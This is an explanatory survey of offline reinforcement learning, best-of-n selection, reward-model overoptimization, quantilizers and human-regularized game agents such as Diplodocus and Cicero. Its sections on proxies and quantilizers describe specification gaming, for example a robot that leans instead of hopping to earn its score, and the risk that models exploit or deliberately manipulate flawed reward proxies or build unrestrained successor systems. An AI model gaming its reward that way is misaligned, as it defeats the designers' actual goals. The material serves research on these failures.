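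In Zhou and colleagues' test maze, some recorded attempts took a detour to the goal and others followed only the beginning of a shortcut. The best recorded attempt scored 71.8. The new method averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for Decision Transformer and 54.0 for imitating the top tenth of attempts. On a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a tray, the new method succeeded 48% of the time and plain imitation 7%. On a task with a blocked drawer, the new method succeeded 68% of the time and plain imitation 61%, so plain imitation was already joining the task's two stages fairly well. The method depends on accurate simulation, and Zhou and colleagues leave tasks with random outcomes as an open problem.

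### Why value learning overrates untried actions

The maximum in the Bellman update covers every available action, including those nobody took, whose values a network has to estimate. Suppose there is also a locked door at M that nobody tried. Its true value is 0, but the network estimates 1.3. The maximum then picks the door, the step from A to M also gets a value of 1.3, and the learner walks to the door and stays there. Practice in the maze would soon correct the estimate, but an offline learner has only the recorded demonstrations.

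This can happen even when the guesses are not too high on average. If twenty untried actions are all worthless and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of the twenty guesses will average about 0.37. The update passes this error back to earlier positions, where further errors can add to it. *ASTRO* (2025) names two persistent problems in offline reinforcement learning, which are overestimated values and situations that differ from those in the data.

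Conservative Q-learning (CQL), published in 2020, deals with overestimation by adding a penalty for each recorded step:

ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action),

where the sum is over all actions. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the values of untried actions relative to recorded ones. If the values at M are 1 for right, 0 for left and 1.3 for the door, the penalty for a recorded right turn is 1.00. Lowering the door's value to 0 reduces it to 0.55. The penalty equals the cross-entropy loss of an imitator whose probabilities are proportional to exp Q, so CQL in effect combines value learning with imitation.

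Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from 2021, estimates how good a position is from recorded steps alone, without evaluating untried actions. It gives more weight to results that are better than its current estimate. Squared errors get a weight of κ when the result is better than the estimate and 1 − κ when it is worse. At M, half of the records lead to a reward of 1 and half to 0. With κ = 0.5, the estimate is the average, 0.5. With κ = 0.9, it is 0.9, and as κ approaches 1, it approaches the best recorded result. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, with exponentially more weight on those that did better than the estimate. At a typical setting, a right turn at M counts about 22,000 times as much as a left turn.

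CQL and IQL can't discover a good action that is missing from the data. If nobody had ever turned right at M, they would have no evidence for giving that turn a high value. Their performance is therefore limited to roughly that of the best route that recorded steps can form, which may be far better than any recorded route.

Return-conditioned imitation sometimes beats value learning. In tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the value-learning methods did much better on mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, where the data was plentiful but erratic. But Decision Transformer did better than IQL on a task with only 25 human demonstrations, which were already good.

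### Results in larger mazes

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tests stitching more directly. The agent has to move a simple point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid through a maze, so it must control the body as well as find the way. The demonstrations come from programs rather than people. In the stitching datasets, each demonstration covers at most four cells of the maze, and the agent may have to join as many as eight of them. The success rates below are percentages for the largest maze.

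| Method | Point | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with the goal as an input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of the six methods in Park and colleagues (2024) | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| OTA (2025) | 52 | 37 | 79 |
| Kang and colleagues (May 2026) | 95 | 82 | 80 |
| Bae and colleagues (October 2026) | 99 | 88 | – |

In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) traced many earlier failures to a second kind of overestimation. Ordinary networks tend to give similar values to positions that are close together, so they overvalue positions that are near the goal in a straight line but a long walk away around the maze walls. Their network learns its own map, in which the distance between two points represents travel time. They also penalised sudden jumps in value between neighbouring positions, which raised success with the moving point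 from 35% to 95%.

*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of lucky outcomes in the training records, which also affects filtered imitation. Some OGBench mazes contain teleporters that send the agent at random to one of three places, one of which is a dead end. Records of lucky trips make the teleporter look like a shortcut. Many maze agents use a version of IQL that learns only from which position followed which, so it can mistake a lucky result for a good choice. Bae and colleagues identify places where the future is hard to predict, and judge a route through them by all the places it might lead. When trained on short records of the ant, their agent succeeded 92% of the time in the teleporter maze, while none of the seven earlier methods they compared it with exceeded 39%.

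*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that generates intermediate goals instead of relying on passing values backwards. It stitches well in several mazes but does worse than a value-based method in some mazes where the agent is an ant or a humanoid. Robot arms are harder for all these methods. The system by Kang and colleagues succeeded 83% of the time when it had to move one cube, but only 11% with three.

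In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual explanation of why value learning can stitch. Routes through a maze often cross, but in a task with many moving parts, two attempts almost never reach exactly the same situation. The agent has to recognise when two situations are similar enough to join, and the Bellman update does not do that by itself.

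They tested this with agents that move boxes around a grid. In one experiment, the agents practised with one box already in place and then had to move all of them. Some agents that learned values only from the final results of complete attempts also succeeded, and using a larger network often helped more than switching to Bellman updates. Extra layers did not help Decision Transformer, but it imitates actions from fixed records, while these agents learned values and collected 500 million steps of their own experience. The results are therefore good evidence that value networks can generalise usefully, but weaker evidence about offline learning.

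Bellman updates were not always enough either. In another experiment, agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the opposite quarter. An agent with Bellman updates almost always succeeded with one box but never with four. It sometimes moved one box ahead of the others, which created an arrangement it had never seen in training.

### How small departures multiply along a route

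Conservative methods discourage actions that nobody took in similar situations, but they do not keep the whole route close to anything a demonstrator did. How far a route departs from imitation depends on which imitator is the base policy. At M, an imitator that uses only its current position turns right half the time, so a learner that always turns right has a density ratio of 2 for that step. An imitator that uses the whole history would never take the same route from A, so the route has no finite density ratio relative to that imitator.

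Even when every ratio is finite, the ratios multiply. This table shows how much more probable a complete route can become if each step may become slightly more probable than it was under the base policy:

| Limit per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

The longest humanoid routes in OGBench take about 3,000 steps. Over that many steps, a limit of 1.01 per step allows a route to become about 9 trillion times as probable. Keeping a 1,000-step route within a factor of ten would require a limit of about 1.0023 per step. These are worst cases, since a learner would have to reach the limit at every step, and many steps in a corridor involve no real choice.

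CQL and IQL do not set even this per-step limit. They steer the learner towards recorded actions, but a recorded action may be rare. If one person in a thousand took a certain turn and it led to the goal, the learner may take it every time, a density ratio of 1,000 in a single step.

Joining familiar steps can also produce a result that no one demonstrated. Suppose some records show hospital staff taking bottles out of a medicine cabinet, and others show staff throwing away bottles left on a table. A robot rewarded for clearing surfaces and shelves might join the two actions and throw away the medicine. Each step would look like something people did if the network treats the bottles from the cabinet and the table as similar.

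If the imitator uses the whole history, filtering complete attempts limits how much more common a whole route can become. The stitched route from A to the goal never appears in the demonstrations, so its frequency stays at zero under this limit. A designer therefore cannot keep the limit and still get that route.

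## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Besides selecting among recordings of people, designers can have a trained imitator try a task many times and keep the best result. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems reported in open-source software. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one succeeded on 56% of the problems. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

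Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If the model's chance had been 15.9% on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Even at p = 1%, 250 attempts solve a problem 92% of the time, so the model's chance per attempt was probably well below 1% on most of the problems it never solved.

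Several attempts with a cheap model can also solve more problems for less money than one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

Models have improved so much since 2024 that these scores are mainly of historical interest, but sampling many answers and selecting one has become routine. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as widely used in the later training stages of leading models. In 2026 researchers were still working out how many answers developers can usefully sample when they have no reliable way to tell which is best.

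### Why a verifier matters

On SWE-bench Lite, the successful attempts were identified by running the software's own tests. A program that checks whether an answer is correct, as these tests do, is called a verifier. The 56% figure depends on choosing answers with the same tests that the benchmark uses for marking, and a programmer with a new bug may not have tests that good.

Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems, where they had no verifier to choose an answer. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the right final answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples per problem, and on 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers then picked one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. With either method, the extra samples raised the share of problems answered correctly by at most 0.9 percentage points,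 from 40.5% to 41.4%.

As in chess, a vote favours the most common answer, so a correct answer that appears five times in 10,000 samples will almost always lose to a more common mistake. A verifier can identify the correct answer even if it appears only once.

The mathematics figures probably overstate what the models could do, because the researchers checked only the final answers. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A proof checker is stricter because it examines every step. More samples don't help a model that has almost no chance of success. On a set of competitive programming problems, none of the eight Pythia models solved any in 10,000 attempts.

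### How far selection can change behaviour

The general method, best-of-n sampling, is to draw n outputs from the base policy, score each one and return the highest-scoring output.

Best-of-n can select an output only if it is among the n samples. If the base policy produces that output with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once is at most n × p. Best-of-n can therefore make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, however the outputs are scored.

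The exact probability leads to the same limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output y, and let G be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is y or something worse exactly when all n draws score no higher than y, which happens with probability Fⁿ. Subtracting the cases where the winner is strictly worse gives

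P(y wins) = Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G) × (Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹).

The first bracket is the probability of y under the base policy. The second has n terms, each at most 1, so the density ratio is at most n.

Beirami and colleagues also prove a limit on the KL divergence from the base policy:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This bound is tighter than the ln n that follows from the density ratio alone, because only the very best outputs become nearly n times as likely. When each output is rare, one that beats a share v of the base policy's outputs becomes n × vⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. With n = 1,000, an output that beats 99.9% of the others becomes about 368 times as likely, while one that beats 99% becomes about 1/23 as likely. Averaging ln(n × vⁿ⁻¹) over the winning outputs gives the formula.

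For n = 1,000, the limit is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, and an output that the base policy produces once in a million draws is selected at most once in a thousand times. The table gives the limits for other values of n. Its last column shows the maximum rate at which the selected output beats a single draw from the base policy on the same score.

| n | KL divergence at most (nats) | A one-in-a-million output becomes at most | Beats a single draw at most |
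|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1 in 100,000 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1 in 17 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n + 1). If a computer draws n + 1 outputs and sets one aside as the base policy's entry, that one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best, so the best of the other n beats it with probability n/(n + 1).

The factor of n limits gains in skill as well as harm. If an imitator writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, the best of 1,000 attempts will be correct at most one time in a million, even with a perfect proof checker. Within that limit, selection can produce much better results than a single demonstrator would. A perfect imitator sampled 1,000 times, with a verifier to pick the best answer, does as well as 1,000 demonstrators working separately would if someone kept their best answer.

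Both limits apply to whatever unit the computer selects. If it picks the best of ten versions of each paragraph before writing the next, a text of 20 paragraphs can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it would be without selection. The factors also multiply if developers retrain the model on its selected answers and then select again.

### A coin for which the formula overstates the drift

Many researchers had treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, and a score that prefers 1. Best-of-n on this model amounts to tossing a fair coin n times and reporting heads if any toss lands heads.

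With two tosses, the result is heads 75% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.13 nats, and the formula gives 0.19. With 1,000 tosses, the result is practically always heads and the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. The true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, because heads started at 50% and cannot become more than twice as likely.

The formula is accurate when the n draws are nearly always different, as they usually are for long texts. It gives too high a value when the same output keeps coming up. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", to which a language model gives few different answers, the formula was already well above the true value at n = 20. Because the error is always in this direction, developers who rely on the formula will think the model has drifted further than it has.

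### Pushing an imperfect score too far

Many tasks have no verifier. For example, nobody can write a program that checks whether advice is helpful. For these tasks, developers use a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what they want. The score usually comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as selection by such a score gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then selected answers with the small models and scored those answers with the large one.

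The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement over the base policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the improvement peaks at 4 nats, or n of about 150, where it equals 1. It falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. By the formula, it would reach zero at about 24 million samples. The proxy score would rise throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

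Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance.

Ordinary random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall by themselves. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, an answer with a higher proxy score is still better on average, though by less than the difference in scores. For quality to fall, some errors must be either systematic or random but occasionally very large. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be systematic error in scoring unusual answers. Their example is a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. Strong selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

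Because the large reward model stands in for people, the experiment leaves out any difference between the preferences people state and what they actually want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Choosing how many samples to draw

Huang and colleagues proved how the best n depends on the accuracy of the proxy. They compare best-of-n with some better policy that a developer would like to match. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

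C/n + √(n × ε²).

C measures how rare the better policy's answers are under the base policy. It is the density ratio of the better policy to the base policy, averaged over the better policy's answers. ε² is the proxy's average squared error on the base policy's answers. The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises because selection favours answers that the proxy overrates.

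The second term is related to the density-ratio limit. If no answer becomes more than n times as likely, the average squared error can grow by at most a factor of n. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy's typical error is 0.01. With 100 samples, the second term is √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1. With 10,000 samples it is 1, the full range of quality, so the guarantee is worthless.

Best-of-n is close to optimal if n is well chosen and the better policy makes no answer vastly more likely than the base policy does. Tasks where each answer is either right or wrong often meet the second condition. If the base policy is right 5% of the time, a policy that is always right needs to make each correct answer only 20 times as likely. The right n is around the largest such ratio for any answer, times a logarithmic factor. When some good answers are far rarer than others, best-of-n can fall short of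 the best achievable result for every n.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It scales an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and never returns an answer below the cutoff. For example, if four equally likely answers have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the cutoff is 0.4, the method returns the third answer 25% of the time and the fourth 75%. Best-of-n with a large n would return the fourth practically every time, even if its high score were a mistake.

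A separate setting controls how cautious the method is and limits the density ratio. Drawing more samples therefore doesn't weaken this limit or the guarantee on quality, as it does in best-of-n.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics with the language model Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model, best-of-n with 8,192 samples lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the cautious method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

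### How much selection the comparisons can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, work out how much more. In their model the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the improvement over the base policy is at most about

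σ √(2 × min{K, ln(pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes ln(pM), further selection cannot bring any more improvement, and it risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

The square root arises because the highest of m random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, so each further gain takes many more draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the quality of any others. Even someone who knew the exact ranking of those answers could do no better than pick the best relevant one.

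The safe amount of selection therefore grows very slowly with the data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on useful KL divergence from 6.4 to 12.6 nats, and the largest possible improvement by only 40%. The useful number of samples can grow faster, because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. The theory suggests that the useful n grows at least as fast as the square root of M, and at most in proportion to M.

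Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak improvement closely followed the predicted curve, but for their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. The labels again came from a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule with human comparisons. The main experiment measured the height of the peak, not the amount of selection needed to reach it, so the advice on how much selection to use depends more on the theory.

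### Quantilizers

In the work on proxies, limiting selection is a way to get better answers. Jessica Taylor had earlier proposed such a limit as a safety measure while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her design, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they are expected to meet a stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

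MIRI gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If the best strategy would crash the market, and the goal doesn't mention crashes, a system that always takes the highest-scoring action will crash it. A 0.1-quantilizer might also choose that strategy, but with at most ten times the probability it has under the trusted distribution.

The same reasoning covers every kind of harm that the designer forgot. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which must not be negative, and let γ(a) be its probability under the trusted distribution. As with filtered demonstrations, the quantilizer's probability for any action is at most γ(a)/q, so

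expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

If human traders cause an average of $100 of hidden damage a day, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $1,000 a day in expectation. The designer only needs to know that people do little damage, not what the damage is. A limit on KL divergence alone gives a weaker guarantee, since it constrains rare actions less.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee does better at the stated goal. Any action could cause the hidden harm, so a method that keeps the guarantee can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. Within that limit, the best method is to raise the probability of the highest-scoring actions to the maximum and continue down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

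The argument that limits a quantilizer's expected harm also applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer therefore have the same tenfold limit. When no action is very common, the quantilizer's action beats a single draw from the base policy 95% of the time, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10, but the quantilizer also moves further from the base policy on average, by 2.30 nats instead of 1.40. A computer can run the quantilizer by estimating the score threshold for the top tenth of actions and then drawing actions until one exceeds it, which takes ten draws on average.

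### Where the guarantee falls short

A tenfold limit offers little protection when the harm is already common. If 5% of the programs in the trusted distribution have a security flaw, and those programs happen to score highly, half of a 0.1-quantilizer's programs may have the flaw. If more than 10% have it, all of the quantilizer's programs may have it too.

The argument about hidden harm also assumes that the stated goal leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines goals that also leave out benefits. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The demonstrations then look harmless on average, but a quantilizer may choose only from the harmful half. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation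 has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. A system trained only to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Because the systems learned from a limited number of demonstrations, they only approximated true quantilizers.

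Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a harmful scheme takes one unusual trade on each of five days, and people make each of those trades 1% of the time, they would complete the scheme by chance once in ten billion tries. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh every day could make each trade 10% of the time and complete the scheme once in 100,000 tries. Choosing a plan for all five days at once restores the tenfold limit, but the system can then do no better than the top tenth of five-day plans.

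A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. Someone has to build that distribution, and a model fitted to human behaviour may give a dangerous action a much higher probability than people do. The distribution must also assign low probability to the actions we want to avoid. MIRI discusses the risk that a system with a modest goal might build another system that pursues the goal without restraint. A quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is rare in the trusted distribution. That was a safer assumption in 2015 than it is now, when people routinely hand difficult tasks to AI systems.

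The other drawback is weaker performance. MIRI says that avoiding extreme strategies reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as the risks. If a cure for a disease is a one-in-a-billion idea under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer can reliably propose it only if q is about one in a billion. The limit on hidden harm is then a billion times the harm people cause.

This makes quantilizers hard to reconcile with the systems AI developers expect to build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans on the assumption that nothing fundamental limits AI to human level. A mild quantilizer over human actions would stay close to what people already do, but one that matched much more capable systems might need a q so small that its guarantee would mean very little.

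## Diplomacy agents that search while staying close to human play

A quantilizer sets a fixed cap on how much more likely any action can become. A designer can instead penalize an agent for departing from an imitator, so that it makes an unusual move only when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. Researchers at Meta AI developed this method because an agent that plays too differently from people cannot cooperate with them.

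The main test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, even a rival's, and players can hardly win without such help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. When a game ends in a draw, the players share one point in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each controls. The average score is therefore one seventh, or about 14%.

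In a two-player game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays enough games against copies of itself approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee disappears when players need each other's help. For example, cars trained only with copies of themselves might all learn to drive on the left, which fails where people drive on the right. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) discusses DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in seven-player games with six people, its average score was 13% and it ranked 32nd of 43 participants.

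### Why imitators play worse than the people they copy

An imitator learns human conventions but often plays worse than the people it imitates, although in theory a perfect imitator at temperature 1 would match their average. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the Maia chess bot trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level, even at low temperature. Go programs trained on the games of top experts had reached only a middling expert level.

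The likely reason is that strong players calculate. Suppose four moves look equally sensible, but three of them lose a piece five moves later. An expert works this out and always plays the fourth. A network that can't look that far ahead learns only that experts play one of four sensible moves, so it gives each a probability of 25% and loses the piece three times out of four. Lowering the temperature does not help, because no move stands out. Jacob and colleagues mention an exception that fits this explanation. The Maia bot does keep up in the fastest games, where people have little time to calculate.

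### A price for unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, adds search to the imitator. For each possible move a, the search estimates a value Q(a), the score the agent can expect after making it. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

expected value − λ × KL(π from τ),

where τ is the imitator and λ (lambda) is the price of each nat of divergence. The solution is

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

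where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this policy into the objective, which then equals λ ln Z minus λ times the KL divergence of the chosen policy from the solution. The first term is fixed, and the second is smallest when the two policies are the same.

For example, suppose the imitator usually holds its position, sometimes advances, and rarely attacks, but the search rates the attack highest:

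| Move | Imitator | Value | piKL, λ = 0.5 | piKL, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 70% | 0.3 | 58% | 7% |
| Advance | 25% | 0.5 | 31% | 19% |
| Attack | 5% | 0.8 | 11% | 74% |

At λ = 0.5, the attack has a weight of 0.05 × exp(1.6) = 0.25, out of a total of 2.20 for the three moves. The agent always attacks as λ approaches 0 and becomes the plain imitator as λ grows.

In Diplomacy, a move's value also depends on what the other six players order simultaneously. The agent therefore simulates the turn many times. The imitator generates up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, and a network trained on human games estimates the value of the resulting positions. Over the repetitions, every simulated player shifts towards orders that do well against the others' choices, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the imitator. The agent then chooses its actual orders according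 to the average of its simulated choices.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the standard method of strong game programs. It explores possible continuations, focusing on moves that have done well so far or to which the imitator gives a high probability. Earlier research had shown that this amounts to an approximate KL penalty, but with the divergence measured in the opposite direction.

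### Stronger play and better predictions

It would be natural to expect a trade-off, in which search makes the agent stronger but less human. In chess and Go, a little search improved both. The table shows how often each model's top choice was the move that a person actually played:

| Players | Imitator alone | With search, at the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
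| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Search improved predictions more for stronger chess players, as one would expect if they calculate more. Each chess model gained even more from search when predicting players stronger than those it had trained on. Earlier work had found that search made predictions of human moves worse, but it used a standard chess engine's settings, which give the imitation model less influence.

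With some settings, the searching agent won more than 90% of its games against the plain imitator and still predicted human moves better than the imitator did. Both agents sampled their moves at temperature 1, so the imitator also made random errors that a lower temperature would have removed. The researchers did not test the agents against people.

In Diplomacy, the agent with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders less well, but it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted about 6% better. In games among eight different agents, this version had an average score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for an agent that searched without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitator. A small penalty therefore seems to help the agent win, at least when some of the other players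 are human-like.

### Diplodocus, Cicero and Hanabi

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues added the penalty to self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned from games against itself in which every player was penalized for departing from a fixed model that imitates people. Because people differ in skill, Diplodocus models the other players with several values of λ, from 0.1 down to 0.0001. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it plans for human-like partners while facing almost no penalty for its own departures.

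The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Among participants with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. The highest-ranked person averaged 25% over 13 games. An agent trained to respond as well as possible to a plain imitator came sixth, with 23%. The standard errors for the agents are about four percentage points, so Diplodocus was at least as good as the experts in this group but not clearly better than the best of them. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

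Diplodocus cooperated well but did not always play like a person. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra recalls that the agent repeatedly found strategies experienced players would usually avoid. It often abandoned areas people would consider vital to push into others that were easier to defend.

Cicero, announced later in 2022, plays the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. It infers from the conversation what the other players intend to do, plans its orders with a version of piKL, and uses a language model to write messages that support the plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once.

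*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a later test in which Cicero won 20 of 24 games, and presents this as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero filled about four of the seven seats in an average game, with people in the rest. If all players had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games, so it did outperform people, but by less than its 20 wins suggest. People could also often tell which players were Cicero, even in their first game against it.

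Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player sees only their partner's cards and must work out their own from a limited supply of hints. The pair can score up to 25 points, but three wrong plays reduce the score to zero. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with a model trained to imitate the players in about 235,000 online games. Paired with itself, the model averaged 19.7 points, compared with 15.9 for the people in the data, partly because it always took its most probable action.

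Hu and colleagues built their agent, piKL3, by first running piKL with several values of λ to simulate partners of different skill. They then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to play well with those partners, penalizing it for departing from human play. During real games, a further search corrected the agent's worst mistakes.

In the first test, 56 people of varying skill each played with three unfamiliar partners: a human expert, piKL3, and a simpler agent trained with the plain imitator and no penalty. They averaged 14.5 points with the expert, 17.2 with piKL3 and 16.7 with the simpler agent. The experts did badly mainly with beginners, who probably didn't know their conventions. Two experts playing together averaged 23.1, compared with 19.3 for experts playing with piKL3. In a second test, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and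 21.2 with the simpler one. This difference favours the penalty but isn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

Researchers now use the same combination to build simulated people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides simulated human partners for testing Hanabi agents. Plain imitators trained on limited data scored zero in 71% of three-player games, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play reduced this to 0.3%. The resulting partners are much more robust, but they may make fewer disastrous mistakes than people do. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies a similar penalty to simulated drivers over 20 billion steps of self-play.

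### Playing at a requested human level

Some game programs are designed to match people of a chosen level instead of beating them. According to Maia Chess' *introducing maia*, the original Maia consisted of nine networks for ratings from 1100 to 1999, each trained on 12 million games. Its successor, Maia-2, uses a single network for all ratings. For Go, *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes a similar network that takes the players' ranks and the date of the game as input. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individual players from a small number of their games.

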